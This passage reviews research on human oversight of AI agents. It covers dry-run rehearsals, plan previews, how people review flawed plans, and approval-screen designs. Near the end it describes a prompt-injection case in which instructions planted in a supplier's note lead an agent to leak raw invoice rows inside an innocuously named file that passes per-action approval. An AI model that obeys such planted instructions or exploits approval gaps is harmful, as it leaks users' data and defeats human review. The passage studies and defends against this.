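After a rehearsal on a copy, the finished changes can be applied to the original, provided that the original hasn't changed in the meantime. If the agent instead does the task again on the real system, it may not repeat what it did in the rehearsal. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times with each model. Depending on the model, between 19% and 42% of the bugs were fixed in some runs but not in others. A user who approved a successful rehearsal could therefore get a failure when the agent repeated the task.

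The copy also includes only systems the user controls. Nguyen and colleagues left out nine tasks that needed a Google Drive login or that websites blocked as automated traffic. Resetting a virtual machine doesn't undo changes on other people's computers. If the agent sends a real email, the reset removes it from the "sent" folder, but the recipient still has it.

Suppose the bookkeeper now asks the agent to remind Harbour Cafe about its unpaid invoice for 1,840.00. Staged execution can show the exact address, wording and attachment, as long as the copy puts outgoing mail in a folder instead of sending it. It can't show whether the cafe paid this morning, whether the address now belongs to someone else, or whether the owner will be offended and take her business elsewhere. If the reminder turns out to be a mistake, the bookkeeper can send an apology but can't undo the first email.

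Even reading can have effects that a reset won't reverse. Opening a single-use link uses it up, and a query to a paid service costs money even if no one keeps the answer. A team can replace such services with imitations for the dry run, but then the preview's accuracy depends on how closely the imitations match the real services, much as a preview based on a predicted screen depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

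For the reminder, the agent could work on a copy to complete every step except sending. It would then show the bookkeeper the finished message and, once she approved it, send exactly that text to exactly that address. If she or the agent changed a word after that approval, the harness would require her approval again. She would still have to check the bank account herself to see whether the cafe had paid.

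## Whether people notice a flawed plan

A harness can ensure that the agent sends exactly the message the bookkeeper approved, but it can't make her notice a mistake in it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues make this point about Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its users can edit the plan, take over the browser at any time and approve consequential actions such as payments. But if the agent is about to buy museum tickets for a day when the museum is closed, none of these controls helps until the user notices the mistake.

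*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and included some flawed plans. The results are some evidence that people can't tell a good plan from a bad one, but the details of the tasks weaken that evidence.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited participants online to work with an agent that acted as a daily assistant. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulation, so no real money moved. It first wrote a numbered plan with main steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as buying currency or booking a hotel.

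He and colleagues varied two things. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent used it, while others had to take it as it was. Some could check and correct each action as the agent worked, while others saw only an automatic run. This gave four groups:

| | Automatic execution | Execution with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 63 people | 64 people |
| Editable plan | 61 people | 60 people |

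Everyone did the same six tasks in random order. The tasks came from UltraTool, a collection of test problems for agents, and three of the six plans had a flaw:

| Task | What the user wants | Flaw in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | Buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | Both transactions are in one main step, so the agent makes only the first |
| Credit card | Look up a debt, pay $12,000 towards it and check upcoming bills | No step finds the full card number from its last five digits |
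| TV repair | Book a repair for 6 pm tomorrow and get the reservation number | The last step matches none of the agent's actions, and the agent requests the repair twice |
| Alarm | Set a weekday alarm for 7:30 am, but move Thursday's to 8 pm | None |
| Flights | Fly from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and back at night | None |
| Japan trip | Plan a week with seven listed stops and find hotels under 10,000 yen a night | None |

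People allowed to edit the plan could rewrite the text of a step, add a step, delete a step along with everything under it, or split one main step into two. One button opened a list of the actions available to the agent, and another opened the editing instructions from the tutorial.

People who could check the execution saw each proposed action with its details, such as the amount and the account. They could let the action proceed, tell the agent what to change, or choose an action themselves and fill in the details. If they disliked the result, they could give feedback and have the agent try again.

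Participants earned £8.10 an hour, plus a bonus of £0.05 for every high-quality plan and every correct result, up to £0.60 over the six tasks.

### Trust in good and bad plans

For each plan, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that executing it could produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated the quality of the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that a plan covered the whole task with all the necessary details. They then scored each answer for calibrated trust:

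```
score = 1 if the person trusts the plan and its quality is 5
        1 if the person distrusts the plan and its quality is below 5
        0 otherwise
```

They scored trust in the execution in the same way, using whether the final result was correct instead of the quality of the plan.

For a flawed plan that people could not edit, the average score is the share of people who distrusted it, which ranged from 3% to 21%. The scores of people who could edit are harder to interpret, because someone who repaired a plan and then trusted it also scored 1. The next table therefore covers only the two groups that could not edit the plan. In the distrust column, the first figure is for the group with automatic execution and the second is for the group that checked each action.

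| Task | Plan | Distrusted the plan | Correct result, automatic | Correct result, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Flawed | 11%, 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit card | Flawed | 21%, 11% | 78% | 72% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 10%, 3% | 44% | 42% |
| Alarm | Correct | 6%, 3% | 95% | 89% |
| Flights | Correct | 13%, 16% | 98% | 91% |
| Japan trip | Correct | 19%, 19% | 6% | 23% |

On average, about 13% of these participants distrusted a flawed plan and about 13% distrusted a correct one, so they did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Across all four groups, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

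He and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.72 between a plan's quality and *calibrated* trust, and conclude that people calibrate their trust well when the plan is good. But the formula for calibrated trust would produce a high correlation even if nobody read the plans. Someone who trusts all six plans scores 1 on the three correct ones and 0 on the three flawed ones. That averages 0.50, and the four groups averaged between 0.50 and 0.51.

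The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of a risky task, because people in a small pilot study had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier than the other three. This probably makes the result more discouraging, since participants tended to trust a plan less when they saw more risk in the task, yet they were no more likely to distrust the flawed plans than the good ones.

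### What editing did to the plans

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their changes raised the currency plan's average quality from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4. This small rise reflects a few complete repairs. Only about 14 people (10% of one editing group and 13% of the other) got both transactions done, compared with nobody who had a fixed plan.

Editing did not help with the other flawed plans. The credit card plan stayed at about the same quality, and the TV repair plan got slightly worse. All three correct plans also got worse, as some people damaged plans that had needed no changes:

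| Correct plan | Quality before editing | Average quality after editing (two groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 |
| Japan trip | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 |

Accuracy fell most on the alarm task. When the agent ran automatically, it set the alarms correctly for 95% of people with the fixed plan but for only 75% of those who could edit it. The plan was already correct, but its first step had a confusing heading, "Set the alarm for every day". The restriction to Monday to Friday appeared only in the details below, so a person might reasonably want to change the heading.

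Participants used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Deleting was risky because the agent took the details for its actions, such as times and amounts, from the sub-steps. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed. Some people probably removed lines that looked redundant but that the agent needed. Other participants asked for an undo button, which the tool lacked.

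These figures may slightly understate the damage, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans. Across all six tasks, the agent got 54% right with neither editing nor checking, 53% with checking alone, 47% with editing alone and 56% with both. These differences were not statistically significant.

### Checking while the agent works

Checking during execution helped most on the Japan trip. The plan was correct and included a step to ask the user to choose one of the proposed routes. But in the automatic run, the agent chose a route itself, usually one that didn't fit the request. Users couldn't have seen this mistake in the plan, because the agent hadn't generated the routes yet.

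Checking raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people with a fixed plan, and from 3% to 22% among people who could edit the plan. This was the only task where checking significantly improved the results, and more than three-quarters of the people who checked still got the wrong trip. To catch the error, they had to compare the chosen route with a long request that listed several places, a date for the deer park in Nara, and the departure and return times.

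The currency task shows more clearly when people notice a problem. With the fixed plan, the agent never made the second transaction, so everyone who distrusted the execution was right. In the group with automatic execution, 11% distrusted the plan beforehand, but 48% distrusted the execution. In the group that checked each action, distrust rose from 20% to 44%. These increases were not just general suspicion at that stage, since only 6% to 11% of the people in these two groups misjudged the result in the alarm and flight tasks, where the agent was usually right.

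Many people who had accepted the currency plan noticed a problem once the agent carried it out, probably because a missing transaction is easier to see in a list of completed ones than in a plan that mentions both transactions. But they couldn't fix it, because the software didn't let them return to the plan or add an action.

Of the 124 people who could check the execution, 114 changed at least one action. They chose an action themselves 445 times and gave the agent written feedback 254 times. The extra control did not improve calibrated trust in the execution, which averaged between 0.64 and 0.66 in all four groups.

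### The cost in effort and confidence

The participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Taking part in planning raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while taking part in execution mainly affected their ratings of effort and of how well they had performed. People who did both needed longer than the planned half hour, and the researchers paid them for ten extra minutes.

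Participants who could edit plans were less confident in the plans, and those who checked actions were less confident in the execution. The group that could not change anything was the most confident. He et al. treat the lower confidence as a drawback, but it may have been justified, since the agent got only about half the tasks right.

People who had used language models more tended to trust the assistant more, but their experience had almost no correlation with how well their trust matched the quality of the plans. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging the results after the assistant carried out a plan.

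### Could participants have seen the flaws?

The currency plan is complete when read as ordinary English. One main step lists buying 10,000 euros and then selling 5,000 dollars, as the user asked. The plan fails because this agent turns each main step into only one action. The flaw is a breach of the plan format, which He and colleagues had explained in the tutorial, and they call it a "grammar error". To catch it, participants had to remember the format rule and realise that the plan broke it.

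The flaw in the TV repair plan is even harder to recognise. Its last step sends the user the reservation number, which is what the user asked for, so a sensible person comparing the plan with the request would have kept it. According to the researchers, participants should have deleted this step or overridden the actions that followed from it. To work that out, they had to look through the available actions, find that none matched the step and guess what the agent would do instead.

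In the credit card task, people might have noticed that five digits are not enough to identify a card. But they could reasonably expect a banking assistant to find the rest of the number.

The low distrust figures are therefore weaker evidence of careless reading than they seem. The experiment does show that a plan in words may not tell people enough about how the software will interpret its steps, as with "older than a year" in the bookkeeper's plan. Someone who had worked with this agent for a month might have learned to split the currency step, but the experiment tested only beginners.

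### Trust that was harmless, and trust that wasn't

The researchers asked people whether executing the plan could produce a correct outcome, but scored the answers by the quality of the plan. This mismatch makes a large difference in two tasks.

The credit card plan had a quality of 3, so everyone who trusted it counted as wrong, yet most of them got a correct result. When the agent ran automatically, it completed the task correctly 78% of the time. The same share of runs matched the researchers' reference list of actions exactly, so a lenient definition of success doesn't explain the figure. *Plan-Then-Execute* states in its appendix that the agent can't carry out this plan correctly because the full card number is missing, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction.

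The Japan plan had a quality score of 5, so the 81% of people who trusted it were counted as right, even though the automatic run succeeded only 6% of the time.

A rough calculation shows how much the scoring matters. Suppose that, within each task, people's trust was unrelated to whether their own run succeeded. In the group with a fixed plan and automatic execution, judging the answers by the outcome would change the average scores as follows:

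| Task | Scored by plan quality | Scored by outcome (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 21% | about 66% |
| Japan trip | 81% | about 23% |

Plan quality is the right standard for judging whether someone found a flaw in the text, but the outcome matters more to a user deciding whether to let the agent start. In this experiment, even a perfect review of the plan would have left a large risk, because the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases with a high-quality plan. In almost half of those failures it used a wrong value, such as the wrong route, and in almost all the others it failed to produce a valid action.

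Only the currency task had a flaw that always caused failure unless someone repaired it. This makes it the experiment's clearest case of harmful trust, but it was also the task that depended most directly on the special format.

### What was at stake for the participants

Nobody in the experiment could reject a plan. People with a fixed plan could only say that they distrusted it, and the agent used it anyway. Their answer did not affect their bonus, which depended on the plan and the result. In the group with no control, reading the plan carefully could not earn anyone more money. Claude Code users, however, can send a plan back, and a later section covers how often they do.

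The tasks also belonged to imaginary users. A person who really wanted to sell dollars might read the plan more carefully, and would know things about her own accounts that no participant could. On the other hand, the participants knew they were in a study and had been taught how to read the plans. People at work may be less attentive, especially after many plans that turned out fine. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger. The next section covers a study of plan mode in Excel, in which people worked on spreadsheets instead.

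GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023, so its error rates are out of date. The limit of one action per step was also specific to this system. An agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, as OpenDev does, can take as many actions as a step requires and might well have made both currency transactions. Newer models probably also write plans with fewer flaws, but the remaining flaws could be harder to find because reviewers see them less often and the steps around them make sense.

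### Later experiments

No direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, but other researchers could reanalyse the experiment because its code, records and interfaces are public in *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"* (2025).

The closest follow-up avoids the problem of the special format. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. The researchers had the model put a wrong step into the plan for analysing product reviews, omit a necessary step from the plan for tidying up meeting minutes, and add irrelevant steps to the plan for a news summary. The other two plans had no planted error. Each draft followed its plan, including any error.

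Participants wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether they had identified the planted error. People judged the work less accurately when it contained an error than when it didn't, as would be expected if they tended to accept whatever they saw. Judging the work here didn't require knowing how a program would interpret the steps. But participants saw the finished draft as well as the plan, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have caught the error from the plan alone.

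Ghosh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether questions about the plan would make people more careful. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

In the raw results, the people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest flawed outputs. They did significantly better than the group that imagined a step failing, but not significantly better than the group given no questions. This second result weakens the preprint's claim that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance.

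A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first:

| Group | Adjusted accuracy, as reported | Rank in the raw results |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for assumptions | 33% | 1st |
| Answered both kinds of question | 42% | 2nd |
| No questions | 52% | 3rd |
| Imagined a step failing | 58% | 4th |

The adjusted analysis exactly reverses the order of the groups. It also reverses the difference between tasks, with people doing better on the flawed outputs, and has more open-minded people doing worse, which would be surprising. The simplest explanation is that the analysis predicted wrong judgements and the preprint labelled them as accurate ones. One passage describes the low figure for the assumptions group as a lower chance of misjudging the output. If so, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% for people who looked for assumptions and 48% for people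 without questions, a useful improvement. Until the researchers clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence that such questions help.

In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues also watched what people did with a plan before any questions appeared. Four read the plan first and used it to judge the draft. Five went to the draft first, and three returned to the plan only when they needed it. The questions made people look at steps they had skipped and go back to the source material. One participant had skimmed the draft without knowing how to begin checking it. When they had to look for assumptions, they realized that the plan relied on information missing from the source material.

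People may also become less careful as they work with an agent. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants planned tasks together with a language model. Before the session, they rated their trust in language models in general at an average of 3.62 out of 7. Afterward, they rated their trust in the system they had used at 5.54. Because the two ratings were about different things, the rise doesn't precisely measure a change in trust. Participants reported a strong habit of checking, but they checked less later in the session. Only 9 of their 178 pieces of feedback diagnosed a problem, typically after they had seen a wrong formula or a result that didn't match the task.

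## What a planning stage changes in the work

A planning stage lets the user catch mistakes, and it can also prompt her to mention things she hadn't thought to say. If the bookkeeper's agent had asked at the start which date "older than a year" referred to, she could have answered in a second, without reading a command or a list of files.

Here, a wish is something the agent couldn't have known until the user said it, and an error is a conflict between the plan and the facts or what she has already said. She only has to know what she wants to state a wish, but to catch an error she has to compare the plan with her request, or with what she knows about the files, and notice that they conflict. The two can overlap, but an experiment that measures one may reveal little about the other.

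### Plan mode in Excel

The Excel prototype that Kumar and colleagues built mainly helps users say what they want. The planning agent reads the workbook and the conversation, asks questions if the request is ambiguous, then writes a plan. If the user skips a question, the agent doesn't ask it again. It makes assumptions where necessary and includes them in the plan. Users can rewrite, add, remove or reorder steps directly, or ask for changes in the chat. They can also have the agent carry out the plan up to a chosen step, then look at the workbook before the agent continues.

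In the researchers' example, a woman asks for a household budget and answers questions about her income and the period to cover. She then removes the debt payments category from the plan because it is irrelevant to her. She might call this correcting a mistake, but the agent could not have known the category was irrelevant, so the change counts here as a wish.

Kumar and colleagues limited the plan to seven one-sentence steps and told the agent to leave out low-level implementation details. A user can learn from such a plan that her budget will have a savings table, but not that the savings formula will leave out December, because the plan contains no formulas.

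The 24 participants, who all knew how to use formulas and had used AI tools before, tried the prototype in February 2026. Each did one task in plan mode and a similar one in "Act Mode", in which the agent starts editing immediately. Both modes ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some participants made a personal budget and a schedule. Others searched a dataset of hotels and destinations for their next holiday and a dataset of films for something to watch.

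The researchers counted the requirements that participants expressed, such as an expense category or a limit on the price of a hotel, and noted what had prompted each one. These are the averages per task:

| What prompted the requirement | Plan mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own initiative | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| A question from the agent | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Reading the plan | 0.7 | none |
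| Seeing the agent's edits to the workbook | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In plan mode, the agent's questions prompted almost six times as many requirements as the plan did. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions. An agent that asked the same questions and then started work without showing a plan might get most of the same benefit. The experiment had no such condition, so it can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the plan.

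The questions seem mostly to have led participants to state requirements earlier. They expressed about the same number of new requirements in both modes (6.5 and 6.4), but added detail more often in plan mode (2.0 times per task, compared with 0.7).

They also spent fewer turns refining the workbook after the agent had edited it, 1.4 on average compared with 2.2 in Act Mode. But including the planning, they took more turns and more time per task in plan mode, 5.3 turns and 10.4 minutes compared with 3.6 turns and 8.8 minutes. The agent produced about 11,000 tokens (word fragments) in plan mode, compared with about 17,000 in Act Mode.

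Kumar and colleagues suggest that people refined less because the workbooks fitted their goals better. People may instead have looked less closely at a workbook once they had accepted the plan for it. The data don't show which explanation is right, because the researchers recorded when a request came and whether it was new, but not whether the agent had made a mistake.

Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first version of the plan, including through the chat, and only two edited it directly. Six used the option to carry out part of the plan.

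### Similar workbooks, different preferences

The finished workbooks had much the same contents in both modes. Kumar and colleagues counted features such as savings goals or task priorities in the budgets and schedules, and the columns of data that people used in the other two tasks:

| Median per workbook | Plan mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the budget | 9 | 10.5 |
| Features in the schedule | 3 | 4.5 |
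| Tables in the budget | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Columns used to choose a holiday or film | 4.5 | 5 |

Each budget figure comes from only about six workbooks, so the large difference in the number of tables may be due to chance. Many of the extra features in the Act Mode schedules were instructions or information about the workbook itself. More importantly, the counts don't measure correctness, so a savings table that subtracts the wrong column counts the same as one that works. The study therefore shows that planning made little difference to what the workbooks contained, but not whether it made them more or less accurate.

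The researchers suggest that the results may have been similar because the agent asked about things that users would have mentioned later anyway, or that it would have included without asking. They also raise the possibility of *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with an automated system's suggestions. Participants answered the agent's questions and mostly accepted its plan, so what the agent treated as important may have shaped the result. If the bookkeeper's agent asked about file formats but not dates, she might answer every question and still never mention the invoice date.

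Participants nevertheless preferred plan mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. The preference was strong among people who made budgets and schedules. People who analysed data were neutral or leaned towards act mode on several questions, including whether the result was worth the effort.

The nine people who expressed more requirements than average at the start of both tasks enjoyed Act Mode more. This makes sense if planning helps mainly by drawing out what people want, since people who can already say what they want have less need for questions. Seven participants said they liked Act Mode because they could refine the workbook more easily or quickly.

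### Plans that change during the work

A plan may get more use when the user can return to it after seeing some results. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a document editor for scientists. A researcher highlights a question in her project notes, and the agent proposes plans for answering it from the scientific literature. She can edit the steps like any list and assign each one to the agent or to herself. She can also run one step at a time and correct its output, for example by removing irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it.

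Sixteen researchers worked on questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window. Both used the same agent, based on GPT-4o, with the same tools for searching the literature. Feng and colleagues coded video recordings to see how people spent each session of about 25 minutes:

| Activity | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with the agent | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Correcting outputs or doing steps themselves | 15.2% | 3.1% |
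| Reading outputs | 33.6% | 54.1% |

Planning took a similar share of the time in both conditions, but the other two differences were statistically significant. In the chat, "planning" meant asking for new work and "correcting" meant asking the agent to change an earlier output, so the categories don't match exactly.

Feng and colleagues interpret the drop in reading time with Cocoa as a shift from passive consumption to active steering. But people also find errors by reading outputs. Reading and correcting together took 57% of the time with the chat and 49% with Cocoa. Reading less does no harm if the tool directs people to what matters, but the researchers planted no errors to test whether it did.

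Participants changed Cocoa's plans much more than people changed the plans in Excel. Across 86 completed steps, they made 28 edits, added 12 steps, deleted four and reassigned 15 between themselves and the agent. They knew their subjects well, and they could change the plan after seeing the results of the first steps. One researcher read the agent's summaries of papers and then added a step asking for possible next steps. Another removed a step about autonomous vehicles because it distracted from the main question.

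These edits express preferences more than they correct mistakes. Some of the preferences arose only during the work, so asking for approval at the start can't reveal them. Some participants did check for problems before continuing. Two went through the agent's list of papers, and one of them explained that a later correction would mean rerunning the steps that followed. However, they were checking a result rather than the text of the plan.

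Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, but their ratings of the two for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. As in Excel, people felt more in control without a measurable improvement in the result. Cocoa combined the plan with step-by-step execution and editable outputs, and the researchers didn't test the plan alone, so the better ratings may have little to do with seeing a plan at the start.

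Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own research. In the lab, most people had assigned every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and one for lack of time. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments and reading papers closely. One person often kept the last step because it concerned the project's new idea and they didn't trust the agent with it. The plan helped this person decide what not to delegate, and they didn't need to spot a particular mistake in advance to do so.

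### Repairing faulty plans

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* comes closer to testing whether people can correct an agent, because its participants started with plans that could contain errors. Its program, AMBIPOM, shows the plan as a diagram. Each box is a subtask for an agent that specialises in code, mathematics, web search or common sense, and the arrows show which results each subtask needs. Thirteen people from one industrial research laboratory repaired plans for eight questions, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average.

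Everyone had an editable plan throughout, so the experiment compared ways of editing it. In the basic version, people could write feedback on the whole plan or change its boxes and arrows by hand. The advanced version also let them write feedback on a selected part of the plan and merge or split steps, by hand or with a model's help.

| | Basic version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63.5% |
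| Completeness of the plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of text feedback (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Mental effort of direct edits (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The advanced tools made the work feel easier, but the plans were no better. The differences are small for a study of 13 people, and the gap in correct answers is about four tasks out of 52. In both versions, participants found giving text feedback less tiring than editing directly, but direct edits matched their intentions more closely. One participant compared asking the model to rewrite the whole plan to "rolling a dice".

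The completeness score gives a point for each of three essential steps, such as finding each university's tuition fee before averaging the fees. Plans scored close to the maximum in both versions, yet about a third of the final answers were wrong. A user who checks only that every necessary step is present would approve most of these plans. The score also counts steps that were already correct when the participant received the plan, so it doesn't measure how many errors people caught.

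Ten of the thirteen preferred to inspect and tidy the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. Running early is a reasonable way to find errors when a failed run wastes only a few seconds of computing, but it wouldn't suit the bookkeeper's deletion or bank transfer.

Even after a user catches an error, the agent may not repair the plan correctly. The researchers tested this separately by damaging 200 correct plans in known ways, which produced 1,150 faulty plans. For each one, they gave a model a written instruction for reversing the damage. On the mathematics problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, and about 55% of the time when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. When the repair required adding a missing step, the rates were 86% for full rewrites and 13%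 for partial ones.

Rewriting only part of a plan leaves the other steps exactly as they were. When the model rewrote the whole plan, it changed up to 3% of the steps it should have left alone, depending on the type of repair. A user who asks in writing for one correction therefore gets a new plan, and she has to check the repaired part and perhaps the rest.

### What people did with plans for a web agent

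Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, expected an editable plan to help in four ways. It could reveal an ambiguous request, let users contribute what they know about the task, draw on their planning skills where these exceed the agent's, and support oversight. In one of their examples, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to search Amazon. If she knows that only Microsoft officially sells the charger, she can change the plan. She would be catching an error, but an easy one, because the plan names the shop and she already knows who sells the charger.

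Mozannar and colleagues use "oversight" partly to mean that people who have seen the plan can watch the agent less closely. But a user who watches less closely is less likely to notice later that the plan was inaccurate or that she misunderstood it.

In a study of Magentic-UI, 12 people used the system for an hour and were asked to run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing the price of aquarium passes with daily tickets. The study didn't compare it with a version that had no plans. Participants often edited plans before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences. Three were disappointed that the agent didn't adopt their changes.

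Several of the errors participants reported appeared while the agent was working. It chose a Monday price for one participant who had asked for a weekend, and it assumed another didn't live in Washington State, which affected the aquarium price. Asking a question at the start would probably have prevented the mistake about residence, but not the one about the day, because the agent already had that instruction.

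One participant said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't clearly understand how the system worked. Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said this defeated the purpose, but trusted the result anyway.

Magentic-UI's largest measured improvement came from a test in which a language model played the user on 162 research-type questions. The model had notes on each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. With the simulated user's help, the agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. But the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck, and supplied its own answer whenever the agent gave none, which happened in 18% of tasks. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback on plans. It also doesn't show what a real user would notice, since few people have a correct plan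 to compare with the agent's.

### Liking a tool and understanding it

Sorted by whether they measured wishes or errors, the four studies look like this:

| Study | Comparison | Stating wishes | Catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Plan mode and immediate editing | Counted requirements and what prompted them | Not measured |
| Feng and colleagues | Cocoa and a chat window | Counted edits to plans, whatever the reason | Not measured separately |
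| *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* | Basic and advanced editing | Not measured | Scored the repaired plans and final answers |
| Mozannar and colleagues | None in the study with people | Reported why people edited plans | Reported individual cases |

The evidence is strongest on what people want, and much of it concerns the questions the agent asks. No study in the table compares how many errors people catch with and without a plan.

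The preference for plan mode in Excel could still mean that people understood the agent better. Fourteen of the 24 participants praised the option to edit or rearrange the plan, but only two used it. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and argue that such features improve the collaboration even when nobody uses them. They cite similar results from Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study of data analysis, in which people felt more in control but performed no better.

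The option to edit a plan can be worth having even when the plan is good and users leave it unchanged. But it protects them only if they can recognise a bad plan, and participants in He and colleagues' experiment distrusted flawed plans no more often than correct ones. The Excel study doesn't show whether its participants would have been better at recognising flawed plans.

Its questionnaire bears more directly on understanding where participants said whether each spreadsheet was what they had been aiming for or was unexpected. Five found it unexpected after using plan mode, and four after using Act Mode. If the plan had given people a clearer idea of what the agent would do, fewer of them should have been surprised. There were too few surprises in either mode to rule out a small benefit, but the figures show no sign of one. Similarly, 22 people were satisfied after using plan mode and 23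 after using Act Mode.

The preference may have other causes. The introduction to Plan Mode included a demonstration of its interface, while the one for Act Mode did not, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected opinions. Participants also explained their answers aloud to the researcher who had run the session. Most questions were about which mode was better, so a slight preference shared by many people could look like a large difference in quality. When participants rated each spreadsheet separately, the two modes scored almost equally.

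In a more direct test, people would predict the result before pressing "Execute". In the budget task, they could write down which expenses the monthly total would include, and the researchers could compare their answers with the finished workbook. A third group would answer the agent's questions without seeing a plan. If that group predicted the total just as well as people who saw the plan, the benefit to understanding would come from the questions rather than the plan.

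## How length, detail and arrangement affect review

How much a preview shows, and in what order, probably also affects how well people can predict an agent's result. The bookkeeper's 1,230-line diff contained the fact that revealed an error, but she was unlikely to find it.

Sometimes that fact lies outside the proposed action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions that an attacker planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

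That request looks fine by itself because the agent is allowed to use the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. It breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put into the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation is visible in the request itself, for example when the recipient is someone the user has ruled out.

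Binding doesn't help here, because the agent would send exactly the file the user approved. A plan preview wouldn't have helped either, since the agent read the supplier's note only after starting work.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

1. *Restate the user's intent.* The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
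2. *Bind the review to the exact action.* The screen shows the actual tool, file and recipient, which come from a separate recorder and not from the agent's description. If any of them changes after the review, the software checks again.
3. *Compose the consequence.* One statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter to it.
4. *Keep every claim checkable.* The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen marks any gaps in the evidence.

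In the invoice example, the restriction "summary totals only" appears at the top of the screen. Text just above the buttons shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. This isn't labeled a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the text with the restriction and decide.

To produce the statement, the software keeps track of where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, that file inherits the origins of everything the agent used to make it:

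```
origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ ... ∪ origins(input k)
```

A file made from a price list and the raw invoices therefore still has the invoices recorded as a source, even if the agent copied only the prices. The agent can't erase this history by renaming or reformatting the file. But the permitted summary also comes from the raw rows, so the software has to check how the agent made a file as well as what it used.

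### Four ways to show a request

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four screens. After two practice rounds, each person approved or refused 12 requests, six harmless and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, shared documents, or purchasing, and each came at the end of a workflow of up to 12 steps.

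| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension accuracy | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | Also the exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and all earlier events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
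| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger, compared with 66 with the plain prompt. Adding information accounted for 27 of the 37 fewer approvals. This effect may be smaller in practice, because the first two screens didn't show the user's restriction and the participants hadn't written it. A real user usually remembers roughly what she has forbidden, so repeating it on the screen may help her less.

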